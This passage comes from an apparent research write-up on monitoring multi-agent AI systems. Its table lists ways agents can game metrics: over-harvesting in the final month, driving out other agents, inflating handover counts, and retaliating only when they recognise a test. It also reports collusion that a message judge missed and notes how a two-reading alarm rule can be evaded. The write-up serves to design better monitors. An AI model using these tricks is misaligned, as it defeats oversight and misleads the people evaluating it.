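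Adding more metrics doesn't help if the same trick satisfies them all. In GovSim's lake scenario, catching all the remaining fish in the final month doesn't lower total catch, equality, survival time or average harvest time. The table lists tricks from earlier sections and a reading that would expose each one.

| Trick | Reading that rises | Reading that falls |
|---|---|---|
| The last contributors stop contributing | Equality of payoffs | Total welfare |
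| Everyone takes double in the final month | Total catch | Stock after the last harvest |
| One agent drives the others away | Remaining stock | Number of agents still in play |
| Two players pass an onion back and forth | Number of handovers | Share of handovers that end in a soup |
| Agents retaliate only when they recognise a test | Response to planted defections | None, until a real defector arrives |

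Colosseum's results support combining evidence from messages and actions. Agents sometimes planned to collude and then didn't, and sometimes gained an advantage without saying anything the judge considered suspicious. Across models, changes in the message and action measures had a correlation of only −0.24, which was not statistically significant, so neither measure could replace the other.

Each additional metric also brings false alarms. If each metric independently raises a false alarm 5% of the time in a healthy group, four metrics will raise at least one 19% of the time, and ten will 40% of the time. A monitor could wait until two readings look bad before acting, but then agents could let any one reading fall as far as they liked. If two members were doing most of the group's work, only one reading might show it.
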